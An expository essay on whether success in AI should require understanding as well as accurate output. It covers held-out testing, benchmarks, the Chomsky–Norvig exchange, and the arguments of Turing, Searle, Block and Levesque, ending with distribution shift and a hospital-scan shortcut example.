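# Should success in AI require understanding as well as accurate output?

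## What output accuracy measures and why some find it insufficient

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems translate text, label images, write software and answer questions. The people who build them mostly judge them by output accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that a system gets right. Some philosophers, linguists and computer scientists think a successful system should also understand what it is dealing with, in some sense that output accuracy doesn't measure. Others reply that right answers are enough, provided somebody has checked them. The two sides disagree about the criterion of success in AI, meaning the standard for judging whether a system has done well enough for some purpose. Their disagreement depends largely on what a count of right answers can establish.

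### Training and testing a model

Most current AI systems are trained models. A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. Suppose a post office wants a machine to read the handwritten digits on envelopes. Its engineers collect 10,000 images of digits, and clerks label each image with the digit it shows. The model starts with arbitrary parameters, so its early answers are no better than guesses. For each image, a training program compares the model's answer with the clerk's label, calculates which small changes to the parameters would have reduced the error, and makes them. After many passes through the images, errors become rare. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get much of their training in the same way, except that each example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the word that came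 next.

High accuracy on the training images is weak evidence that a model can read new ones, because a model with enough parameters could in effect store every training image with its label. Engineers therefore use a held-out test, made up of examples that come from the same source but play no part in training. Suppose they train the model on 9,000 images and set aside 1,000 at random for the test. If the model reads 950 of the 1,000 correctly, its test accuracy is 95%, with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Its accuracy on that office's mail as a whole is probably within two standard errors, or 1.4 points, of 95%.

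This estimate is useful, and the engineers can make it without a theory of how the model works. But it holds only for further cases from the same source. If the post office sells the machine to a country where people put a bar through the 7 and a long upstroke on the 1, the 95% is no guide to how well it will do there, because nobody sampled that country's mail. Researchers call this kind of change distribution shift. The score also doesn't show how a model reaches its answers, since two models that use entirely different methods get the same score if they are right equally often.

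Researchers compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Fixing the tasks beforehand guards against some familiar ways of fooling oneself. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, explains why recent announcements that AI had solved open mathematical problems are hard to evaluate. Companies announce successes and not failures, so readers can't work out the success rate, and they often don't know the cost or how much mathematicians helped. The paper's benchmark gives every system the same 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, to work on without help and with a budget of $300 per problem.

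A benchmark is rarely a held-out test in the post office's sense, because its questions are usually not drawn at random from a well-defined source. Bloom picked the 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, so the share a system solves does not estimate the share it would solve of all 652. Contamination is another problem, because a task's solution may already be in the text a model trained on, and the model can then reproduce it without deriving it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that controlled conditions do not remove this problem. A benchmark score is therefore an exact record of how a system did on a list of tasks, but a less exact guide to how it would do on others.

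### Chomsky, Norvig and two ideas of success

The best-known argument over whether this kind of success is worth having took place in 2011, at Brains, Minds and Machines, a symposium for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 150th anniversary. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the turn towards models that learn probabilities from huge amounts of data. Chomsky's answer, in the transcript at Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, was less sweeping than its reputation. He granted that statistical work on language had had some successes where researchers combined it with known properties of language, and gave the example of finding word boundaries in running speech. In the 1950s he had assumed that one could find them by tracking how predictable the next sound is, since predictability falls at the end of a word. His former student Charles Yang showed that in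 a language like English this method basically finds syllables. It works much better with the added constraint that a word has a peak of pitch or stress.

Chomsky objected to statistical analysis that has no concern for structure. He said it succeeded only under a notion of success that he thought was new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He gave the example of studying bees by filming swarms at length and analysing the film. This would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but they would not care, because they are not trying to predict swarms. Likewise, enough film of leaves blowing outside his office window would yield better predictions of the scene than anyone in the physics department could make.

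Chomsky objected to statistical methods even though he conceded that they could predict accurately. A year later he discussed the same case at more length in an interview, which Katz (2012) published as *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, and said that the physicist and the person predicting from film have "two different concepts of what success means".

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied to Chomsky in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He first worked from a short magazine summary of Chomsky's remarks and added the transcript when it appeared. The linguist Mark Liberman, who had studied under Chomsky, judged Norvig's reading of Chomsky mostly accurate in *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, on Language Log. One of Norvig's main replies is that engineering success is relevant to science because it shows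 that something is working right, and so is evidence, though not proof, that the model behind it is a good one.

Norvig's example suggests that a model trained only to approximate text can learn a distinction that grammarians recognise. In 1957 Chomsky observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never encountered either string. He used the pair to argue against statistical models of word order. Fernando Pereira later trained such a model on newspaper text and found that it rated the grammatical string about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Norvig repeated the experiment with a much cruder model, using books printed between 1800 and 1954 to exclude Chomsky's own sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

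Norvig's other main reply is that accurate modelling has always been part of science. He went through current issues of the journals *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and classed every item as more about accurate modelling than about insight, though he allowed that all had some theoretical insight. This is weak evidence, because he did the classifying himself and admits that he may be biased. Liberman's answer on the bees, in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, is stronger because it takes up Chomsky's own example. The bee scientists it describes had too little data, if they had a problem at all. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, distrusted overly elaborate experiments and studied bees in the field. His student Martin Lindauer recorded one bee's 25 days of life task by task.

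So Norvig and Liberman seem to have the stronger case on the history of scientific method. But Liberman also points out that Chomsky had combined a claim about methods with a claim about goals, and the bee records are not evidence against the claim about goals. Von Frisch and Lindauer gathered their observations to explain how bees navigate and divide their labour, and did not consider the records themselves the achievement.

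Norvig acknowledges that a model can be accurate without providing insight. He tests the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English and finds it right 75.3% of the time, while plain "I before E" is right 79.3% of the time, because words like "science" and "species" violate the "except after C" part. He says a large table of letter sequences could be ten times more accurate than either rule but would offer no concise insight into how spelling works. That insight would require knowledge of sounds, syllables and the languages from which English took its words.

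### The handshake table

Another of Norvig's examples is small enough to work through completely. When the United States Supreme Court convenes, every justice present shakes hands with every other. The court has nine justices, so the number present, n, runs from 0 to 9. How many handshakes are there? One way to answer is to look it up:

| Justices present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
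|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

One can also find the number of handshakes by reasoning. Each of the n justices shakes hands with the n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every handshake twice, once for each person, so the total is n(n − 1)/2. With nine justices, that is 9 × 8 / 2 = 36, as in the table.

The table and the formula give the same answer for every number from 0 to 9. Norvig concludes that they express the same theory, and that anyone who prefers the formula must have a reason other than its predictions, such as that it may give a better grasp of the problem or be more useful if Congress adds a justice. The table has no entry for ten justices, but the formula gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45.

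A held-out test drawn from the present court can't distinguish the table from the formula. Every sitting has nine justices or fewer, so both methods score 100%, however many sittings are tested. Either method is fine for someone who only needs answers for the present court, and the table may even be quicker. The difference matters if the court grows, because no score from the old court could have shown which method a system was using.

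The formula has its own weakness, which Norvig does not discuss. It would still give 45 if the ten justices dropped the old custom and shook hands only with their neighbours, and nothing in the formula would show that the answer was wrong. A person who knows why the formula holds (every pair shakes hands once) can see that it no longer applies. The same person can also adapt the reasoning to the end of a hockey game, where players shake hands only with the opposing team. For two teams of n players, there is no double counting to correct, so the answer is n × n. People could mean two different things by understanding, either having a formula that extends to new cases or knowing what the formula depends on.

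### Whose understanding

Norvig uses the handshake story to ask which explanation gives "us" a better understanding. One can also ask whether a trained model has stored something like the table or arrived at something like the formula. The 2011 exchange does not separate the question of whether a system understands from the question of whether the people who build or use it come to understand anything, though either can happen without the other. For example, the astronomers who compute a tide table understand the tides, although the printed table understands nothing. Conversely, a model might contain the equivalent of the handshake formula somewhere among its billions of parameters without its builders knowing.

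Chomsky's complaint was mainly about what linguists learn. He told Katz that with more data and better statistics one can approximate a huge collection of newspaper text ever more closely, "but you learn nothing about the language". Norvig's reply is also mostly about human understanding. He says nobody can make sense of billions of parameters by inspecting them individually, but researchers can gain insight by studying where a model succeeds and fails and how its learning depends on the data. Linguists are still arguing about this. In *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, Hao (2025) discusses Steven Piantadosi's claim that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, and argues that the resulting crisis in Chomsky's school has less to do with rigour than with the school's limited social ambitions.

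At least one remark on Chomsky's side concerns the machine. Katz, setting out the complaint in an introduction to the interview, says that a search engine can return sensible results for "physicist Sir Isaac Newton" without anyone having taught the computer much about what the phrase means. A user who only wants the web pages has no reason to mind. The question of whether success in AI should require understanding is also mainly about the system. Must it grasp what its words, images or measurements are about to count as a success, or are sensible results enough?

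### Scores near the ceiling

When AI systems got many answers wrong, people could often ignore the question of whether success also requires understanding, because a system that failed the test was unsatisfactory by either standard. In 2026, leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on some tests that their designers meant to be very hard. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

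ARC-AGI-3 is more telling because its makers built it to test something close to understanding. Players face unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, and 62.7% in one where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the first set-up, it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks. When the report says that frontier AI "understands" a game's mechanics, it puts the word in quotation marks.

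When AI systems score near the maximum on a test, one response is to write a harder one. On the 68 Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tried scored 0%, so accuracy can still distinguish better systems from worse ones. But harder questions of the same kind may not satisfy someone who doubts that right answers are enough.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, does not dispute the ARC-AGI-3 result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the system builds symbolic world models, explicit representations of how each game works, and says he feels vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needed them. He says the key question about the system is how robust this ability is. He adds that, as a scientist, he is disappointed by how little outsiders know about how the system works. Chomsky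 has the same complaint, but Marcus makes it while accepting that the system has much of what critics used to say it lacked.

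## What it could mean for a machine to understand

Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect with one another and with other things. This idea is loose enough to cover both having a rule like the handshake formula and knowing why it holds. It also implies that understanding comes in degrees, because a person can grasp more or fewer of the connections. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) take the idea as common ground in *Machine understanding*, a review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science. They say that existing accounts quickly diverge beyond this point, and that accounts of understanding in machines are still at an early stage.

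### Facts, explanations and feelings

Someone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why, or when it will stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), knowledge can come in isolated pieces, whereas understanding seems to involve connections even when its object is small. To understand why a cup of coffee spilled, one has to link the spill to the knee that knocked the table. Understanding also seems to bring abilities that go beyond accepting that something is true. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and work out how changing one part will affect the others. Chen and colleagues report the philosopher James Woodward's view that talk of "grasping" and "seeing" ultimately refers to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

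Understanding takes more than hearing the correct explanation. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but one would expect her to keep asking questions until she saw how the moon's pull makes the water rise and fall.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can understand something without being able to explain it. Few people would deny that a chicken-sexer can know a chick's sex without being able to give any grounds. It sounds much odder to say that somebody understands the American Civil War but can't explain any of it. Stephen Grimm, a co-author of *Machine understanding*, nevertheless thinks that understanding can be inarticulate. Others suggest that people can grasp how a thing works by handling it, before they can describe it. Being able to give an explanation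 doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person can repeat one they don't understand, and it may not be necessary either.

Feeling that you understand something is poor evidence that you do. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that a bad explanation can fully satisfy the person who asked for it, and Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. If people's sincere reports are this unreliable, a chatbot's assurance that it understands a question is very weak evidence that it does.

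### What a system can do and what it has inside

"Grasping" is a metaphor, so anyone who applies it to a machine has to say what it consists in. Chen and colleagues sort the possible answers into two core accounts: an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do, and a model-based account, on which it consists in having the right internal representation of the subject. On either account, they add, anyone who claims that a system understands has to specify the system and what it is supposed to understand, since a program might understand English syntax but not the person typing.

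Defenders of ability-based accounts disagree about which abilities matter. Candidates include making predictions, solving problems, judging between rival explanations and answering Woodward's "what if" questions. The approach goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who identified the meaning of a word with its use. Later philosophers extended this to understanding, arguing that someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in their head. The approach also suits the use of benchmarks to evaluate AI.

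Judging understanding by ability is difficult because an ability always extends beyond the performances anyone has observed. Suppose a system has correctly predicted many falls in a vacuum. It might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can narrow the possibilities, but the number of tests is always finite. One way to justify a broader conclusion is to look at how the system produces its answers, but on a strict ability-based account, this has no bearing on what understanding is. A more serious worry is that two systems might share every relevant ability although only one of them understands. Ned Block tried to construct such a pair with the machine described below.

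On a model-based account, understanding depends on what a machine represents internally. Defenders of this account in AI often speak of a world model, a representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world. The account also explains how some understanding can be deeper than other understanding. A model that includes Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one that includes only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's and the reverse is not true.

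The best objection to model-based accounts is that a system might contain a representation without using it. If neuroscientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of a person who constantly misapplied it, few people would say that this person understood the law. One reply is that the representation must be used to produce outputs, and the definition of a world model that Chen and colleagues quote includes a similar requirement. But they ask whether this makes understanding depend on ability again, and it does seem to. Model-based accounts are also hard to apply, because researchers have not settled which internal properties matter and their methods for detecting them can be unreliable.

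These objections may explain why some authors combine the two accounts. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of something when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to its target and supports reliable prediction. He thinks current systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, place more emphasis on internal organisation and distinguish three levels of understanding by the kind of organisation that supports each. Daniel Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is a form of compression also combines representation with ability.

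### The table that beats the equation

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two accounts with two systems that predict how far an object has fallen after a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, stores a table of the distances observed after one second, two seconds, and so on. The second, EQUATION, computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, it gives ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres.

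The formula ignores air resistance, while the table records how far objects actually fell, so LOOK-UP can be more accurate than EQUATION on times that are in the table. In the example, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs in a test and EQUATION is right on 76%, whereas in the handshake case the table and the formula were equally accurate.

The paper describes two imaginary scientists who agree on all these facts but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, reasoning that scoring well is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it captures something about how the distances come about that is at best implicit in the table. Dr Decode regards a test score as only indirect evidence of understanding.

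They disagree about whether performance constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. A raised body temperature constitutes a fever, while a flushed face is only evidence of one and can mislead a doctor, because people also flush from exercise or embarrassment. If performance constitutes understanding, a system that performs well understands, and there is nothing more to find out. If performance is only evidence, it can mislead, and people who rely on it need some reason to think that it doesn't in this case.

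An ability-based account of understanding can be less crude than Dr Benchmark's. For 2.5 seconds, a time that isn't in the table, EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, and LOOK-UP gives no answer. Someone who thinks understanding is the ability to handle new cases can therefore agree with Dr Decode that EQUATION understands more, though they would disagree about why. On the ability-based account, EQUATION's understanding consists in giving correct new answers, whereas on the model-based account it consists in representing how distance depends on time, and the correct answers are a sign of that representation.

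In practice, AI researchers seem to treat scores mostly as evidence of broader ability. Chen and colleagues point out that a researcher whose system does well on a set of reasoning problems will credit it with general reasoning, not just mastery of those problems. The bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify for practice, shows how this inference can go wrong. Licensing authorities treat a high score as evidence of legal understanding because in people it plausibly reflects relevant knowledge, experience and abilities. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scored in the top 10%. Its score supports the same conclusion only if those qualities go together in a language model as they do in people, which the exam was not designed to test.

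### Requirements about history and experience

Some philosophers would say that a system with the right abilities and the right model might still not understand, because understanding also requires the right history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a photograph "class 949". One could try to work out what the classifier understands the photograph to show by examining which image features go with the label, or which photographs receive it. A defender of the history requirement would instead ask what was in the training images and what the people who labelled them had in mind. The images showed strawberries and the labellers had strawberries in mind, and on this view that is why the system's label is about strawberries.

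In another of the paper's examples, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex from their conversations. A second Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. A reader may be tempted to say that the system understands only the first Alex. Neither its abilities nor its internal model can justify that distinction, so the temptation must come from the system's history of having talked only with the first Alex.

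Philosophers disagree about whether understanding depends on how a person acquired it. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a dyslexic reader whose misreadings of an error-filled history book miraculously correct every error. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the history. Pritchard and others find it implausible that sheer luck could produce understanding, and say that a person has to reach it by a reliable route. Philosophers have a similar dispute about language models. Some hold that a model's words can refer to strawberries because people who had encountered strawberries wrote its training text. Their critics say that a proper connection with the world requires senses and bodily movement, or an intention to communicate.

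The other optional requirement is experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not yet had the experiences needed to understand the word. The requirement is most plausible for understanding other people, such as someone who is grieving. It does not readily settle whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands, and there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. Even someone who sympathises with the requirement could say that people gain a good internal model of love through experience, but that the model itself is the understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that history and experience may matter more for an AI therapist or companion than for a system that people use purely as a tool. That seems right, so a criterion of success for a system that predicts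 falling objects can probably leave experience out.

### Turing's replacement for the question

The mathematician Alan Turing hoped to avoid this sort of argument. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

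Turing was writing about thinking, but one could turn his test into an ability-based account of understanding, in which to understand is to converse as a person does. His own remarks on understanding don't go that far. He compares the test to a viva voce, an oral examination used to discover whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

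Each of these questions asks what would follow if a word were different, so Turing's examiner is testing for much the same thing as Woodward. Passing such an examination is presumably evidence of understanding rather than the understanding itself, so a person could accept Turing's test as evidence and still hold a model-based account.

Turing rejected the requirement of experience. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People normally adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about a machine's feelings, but it doesn't show that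 feelings are irrelevant.

### Searle's Chinese Room

The most famous attack on behavioural tests came thirty years later, when Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

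Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He has rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in Chinese stories and questions, and he follows the rules to pass back strings of symbols. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. People also pass in English stories and questions, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English.

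If Searle is right, no amount of correct conversation constitutes understanding. His argument also covers how a computer produces its answers because, he says, a person could follow any formal rules the computer follows and still understand nothing. This threatens many model-based accounts of understanding too. A program might contain an elaborate model of restaurants, but if the model consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them, Searle could consult and update it by hand without ever learning that the story was about a hamburger. He says the difference between English and Chinese for him is that he knows what the English words mean.

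The most common objection is the systems reply. Its proponents accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises all of it and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. His opponents can say that his head now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the only reason to think the Chinese subsystem understands is that its answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

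Searle is right that the systems reply on its own begs the question. But his confidence that the man would still not understand also needs support. It is an intuition about someone who has memorised a rulebook that nobody has ever seen, and it might change if we knew what was in the book.

### Block's list of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block avoided this difficulty by describing a machine with no hidden workings. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His argument applies equally well to understanding.

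People could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. Block imagines that a large and clever team lists every one in which at least one party's contributions make sense, and that a machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on for the hour.

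The machine has a sensible answer to everything, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of it and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability at chess from them.

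Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent, such as searching a list of other people's answers. He doesn't think an intelligent machine must work like a human brain, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians because their psychology differed from ours.

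One objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block's own calculation supports it. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings of sentences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because people who say that intelligence just is the capacity for sensible conversation are making a claim about a concept, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

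A defender of ability-based accounts could try to exclude the machine by definition, for example by requiring that a system not rely on an explosively large search. Block answers that this is a condition on internal processing, so the defender has conceded that such processing matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, an ability-based account can exclude the machine based on its behaviour alone.

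Block's reply is nevertheless strong against the view that sensible conversation constitutes understanding, but it is much weaker against the view that conversation is evidence of understanding. Shopkeepers accept banknotes, although a perfect forgery is logically possible, because perfect forgeries are very hard to make. Similarly, the value of conversation as evidence depends heavily on whether a memorising machine could exist. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how much information such a machine could store and transmit under the laws of physics. According to Shieber's own summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), such a machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

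### Adding twenty numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) makes a similar argument with a task simple enough to analyse completely. He replaces the Chinese Room with a Summation Room. The person inside doesn't know how to add, but receives a sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers from people outside and has to use a book to return the total.

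Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty, where the correct total is listed. A person who uses Book A always gives the right answer but, Levesque says, is plainly not adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer is. So far, the example supports Searle and Block.

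But Book A can't exist. Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. (The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, which makes the problem worse.) A partial table doesn't help. Levesque thought 10²⁰ entries was about the most anyone could build in 2009, and the chance that a table of that size includes a randomly chosen list is 10²⁰ / 10²⁰⁰, or one in 10¹⁸⁰.

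Book B, by contrast, is more like a pamphlet. It has a 100-entry table of the sums of every pair of single digits, and four short procedures for using it. Suppose the running total for a column is 058 and the next digit is 7. The person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, so the last digit is 5 and there is a 1 to carry. The entry for 1 and 5 is 06, so the middle digit is 6, with nothing to carry. The entry for 0 and 0 is 00, so the new total is 065. After adding all twenty digits in the column, the person writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column on the left, repeating this until all ten columns are done.

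These few pages give the right total for all 10²⁰⁰ lists. Levesque says that a person who memorises them has learned to add, because children learn to add at school in essentially the same way. So Searle was too quick to assume that memorising a rulebook makes no difference, since whether it does depends on the book.

Levesque also considers a more devious way to get the right totals. His Book C relies on a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries and is just about feasible. The person uses the device repeatedly to work through the list. Levesque counts this as addition too, because it treats each ten-digit number as a single digit in a much larger base. He claims more generally that a system that can't store the answers has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that any such procedure is addition, however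 strange it looks. He argues for this without proving it for every conceivable procedure, but it is hard to think of an exception. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would supply every answer in one step, and Levesque agrees that a person who used it would not be adding.

So on a task with too many possible inputs to store, perfect behaviour over all of them shows that a system is computing its answers. This is about as strong as behavioural evidence gets. It is not a logical proof, since Block's table is logically possible and would behave the same way, but anyone assessing a real machine can disregard tables that won't fit in the universe.

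Computing the answers may still fall short of understanding. Levesque admits that a person who has memorised Book B may not realise that he is adding, and may never have heard of addition. He may not even recognise the symbols as numbers. Like someone who has the handshake formula, he has a rule that covers every list, but he may have no idea why it works or what it is for. Searle could accept all this, since he says in his own paper that his adding machine understands nothing. The weakest step in Levesque's argument is letting knowing how to add stand in for knowing Chinese, because Searle's complaint was that he didn't know what the Chinese symbols meant. The Summation Room is a good answer to people who worry that a perfectly behaved machine might be a giant table, but it isn't a complete answer to Searle.

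### Why a high score is weaker evidence

Nobody can check a system on 10²⁰⁰ lists, and if its builders have the test questions in advance, a table only has to be as big as the test. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, gives the example of a device tested on 100 strings of a billion bits each. A table of those inputs and outputs would take about 200 billion bits, which is large but possible. The Summation Room would need a much smaller table. A test of 1,000 lists, with 200 digits in each list and 12 in each answer, has 212,000 digits. A cheap phone could store them and score 100%, but it would fail on a list that wasn't on the test.

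Tables can also do well on questions that are only slightly new. Levesque's lists are spread evenly over a vast number of possibilities, so storing some of them gains almost nothing. Human conversation is more repetitive, and Block suggested that a machine with a fairly small stock of stored conversations and some tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test. He had in mind ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) distinguishes intelligent behaviour from a "good semblance" of it that simple tricks can produce. A test with a limited range of questions may not reveal the difference.

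Fresh questions provide much better evidence. If an examiner draws 1,000 lists at random after the builders have finished, a stored table will almost certainly contain none of them, so a perfect score rules out a table. The method could still be faulty. Suppose a program adds correctly unless the twenty digits in some column total 150 or more, in which case it loses a carry. The digits in a column can total as much as 180, but in random lists they usually total about 90, and fewer than one list in 200,000 has a column that reaches 150. A test of 1,000 random lists therefore has less than a one in 200 chance of exposing the fault. But if a shopkeeper uses the program to add twenty prices that all end in 99, the digits in each of the last two columns total 180, and the answer is wrong. Levesque's argument doesn't apply to this program, because it covers only a system that is right on every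 list, and a perfect score on 1,000 lists doesn't establish that.

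## Accuracy when conditions change

The adding program that loses a carry does the same task in the shop as in the test, but with different numbers. This change in inputs is called distribution shift. The post office's machine would also face it in a country with different handwriting. Shift causes trouble because training examples never fully determine what a model will do with other inputs.

### Many rules fit the same examples

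The formula n(n − 1)/2 fits all ten entries in Norvig's handshake table, from no justices to nine. So does this longer formula, whatever number k is:

n(n − 1)/2 + k × n(n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 9)

For any n from 0 to 9, one of the ten factors after k is zero, so the added part is zero. For ten justices, the factors multiply to 3,628,800. The answer is 45 if k is 0 and 3,628,845 if k is 1, and choosing a different k can give any other answer. An eleventh entry in the table would rule out every k except 0, but a longer formula could still fit all eleven entries and give the wrong answer for the twelfth.

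So a trained model's answers to unfamiliar cases depend not only on its examples but also on their order, the kind of function its engineers chose and its starting parameters. Training methods tend to produce simple rules, which helps in the handshake case, but the simplest rule that fits the data may be wrong.

### A classifier that recognises the hospital

Suppose engineers train a classifier to detect a lung disease, using 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals. Hospital A is a specialist centre, and 900 of its scans show the disease, compared with 100 of hospital B's. Hospital A's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. The classifier learns to label a scan "ill" if it has the mark and "healthy" if it doesn't. It labels 900 scans from each hospital correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. A held-out test set from the same two hospitals would give about the same figure.

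This classifier misses all 100 of B's sick patients and labels all 100 of A's healthy patients ill. In a new hospital, where half the patients are ill and the scanner prints no mark, it would call everyone healthy and be right half the time. The mark is a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the available data but isn't what makes it right.

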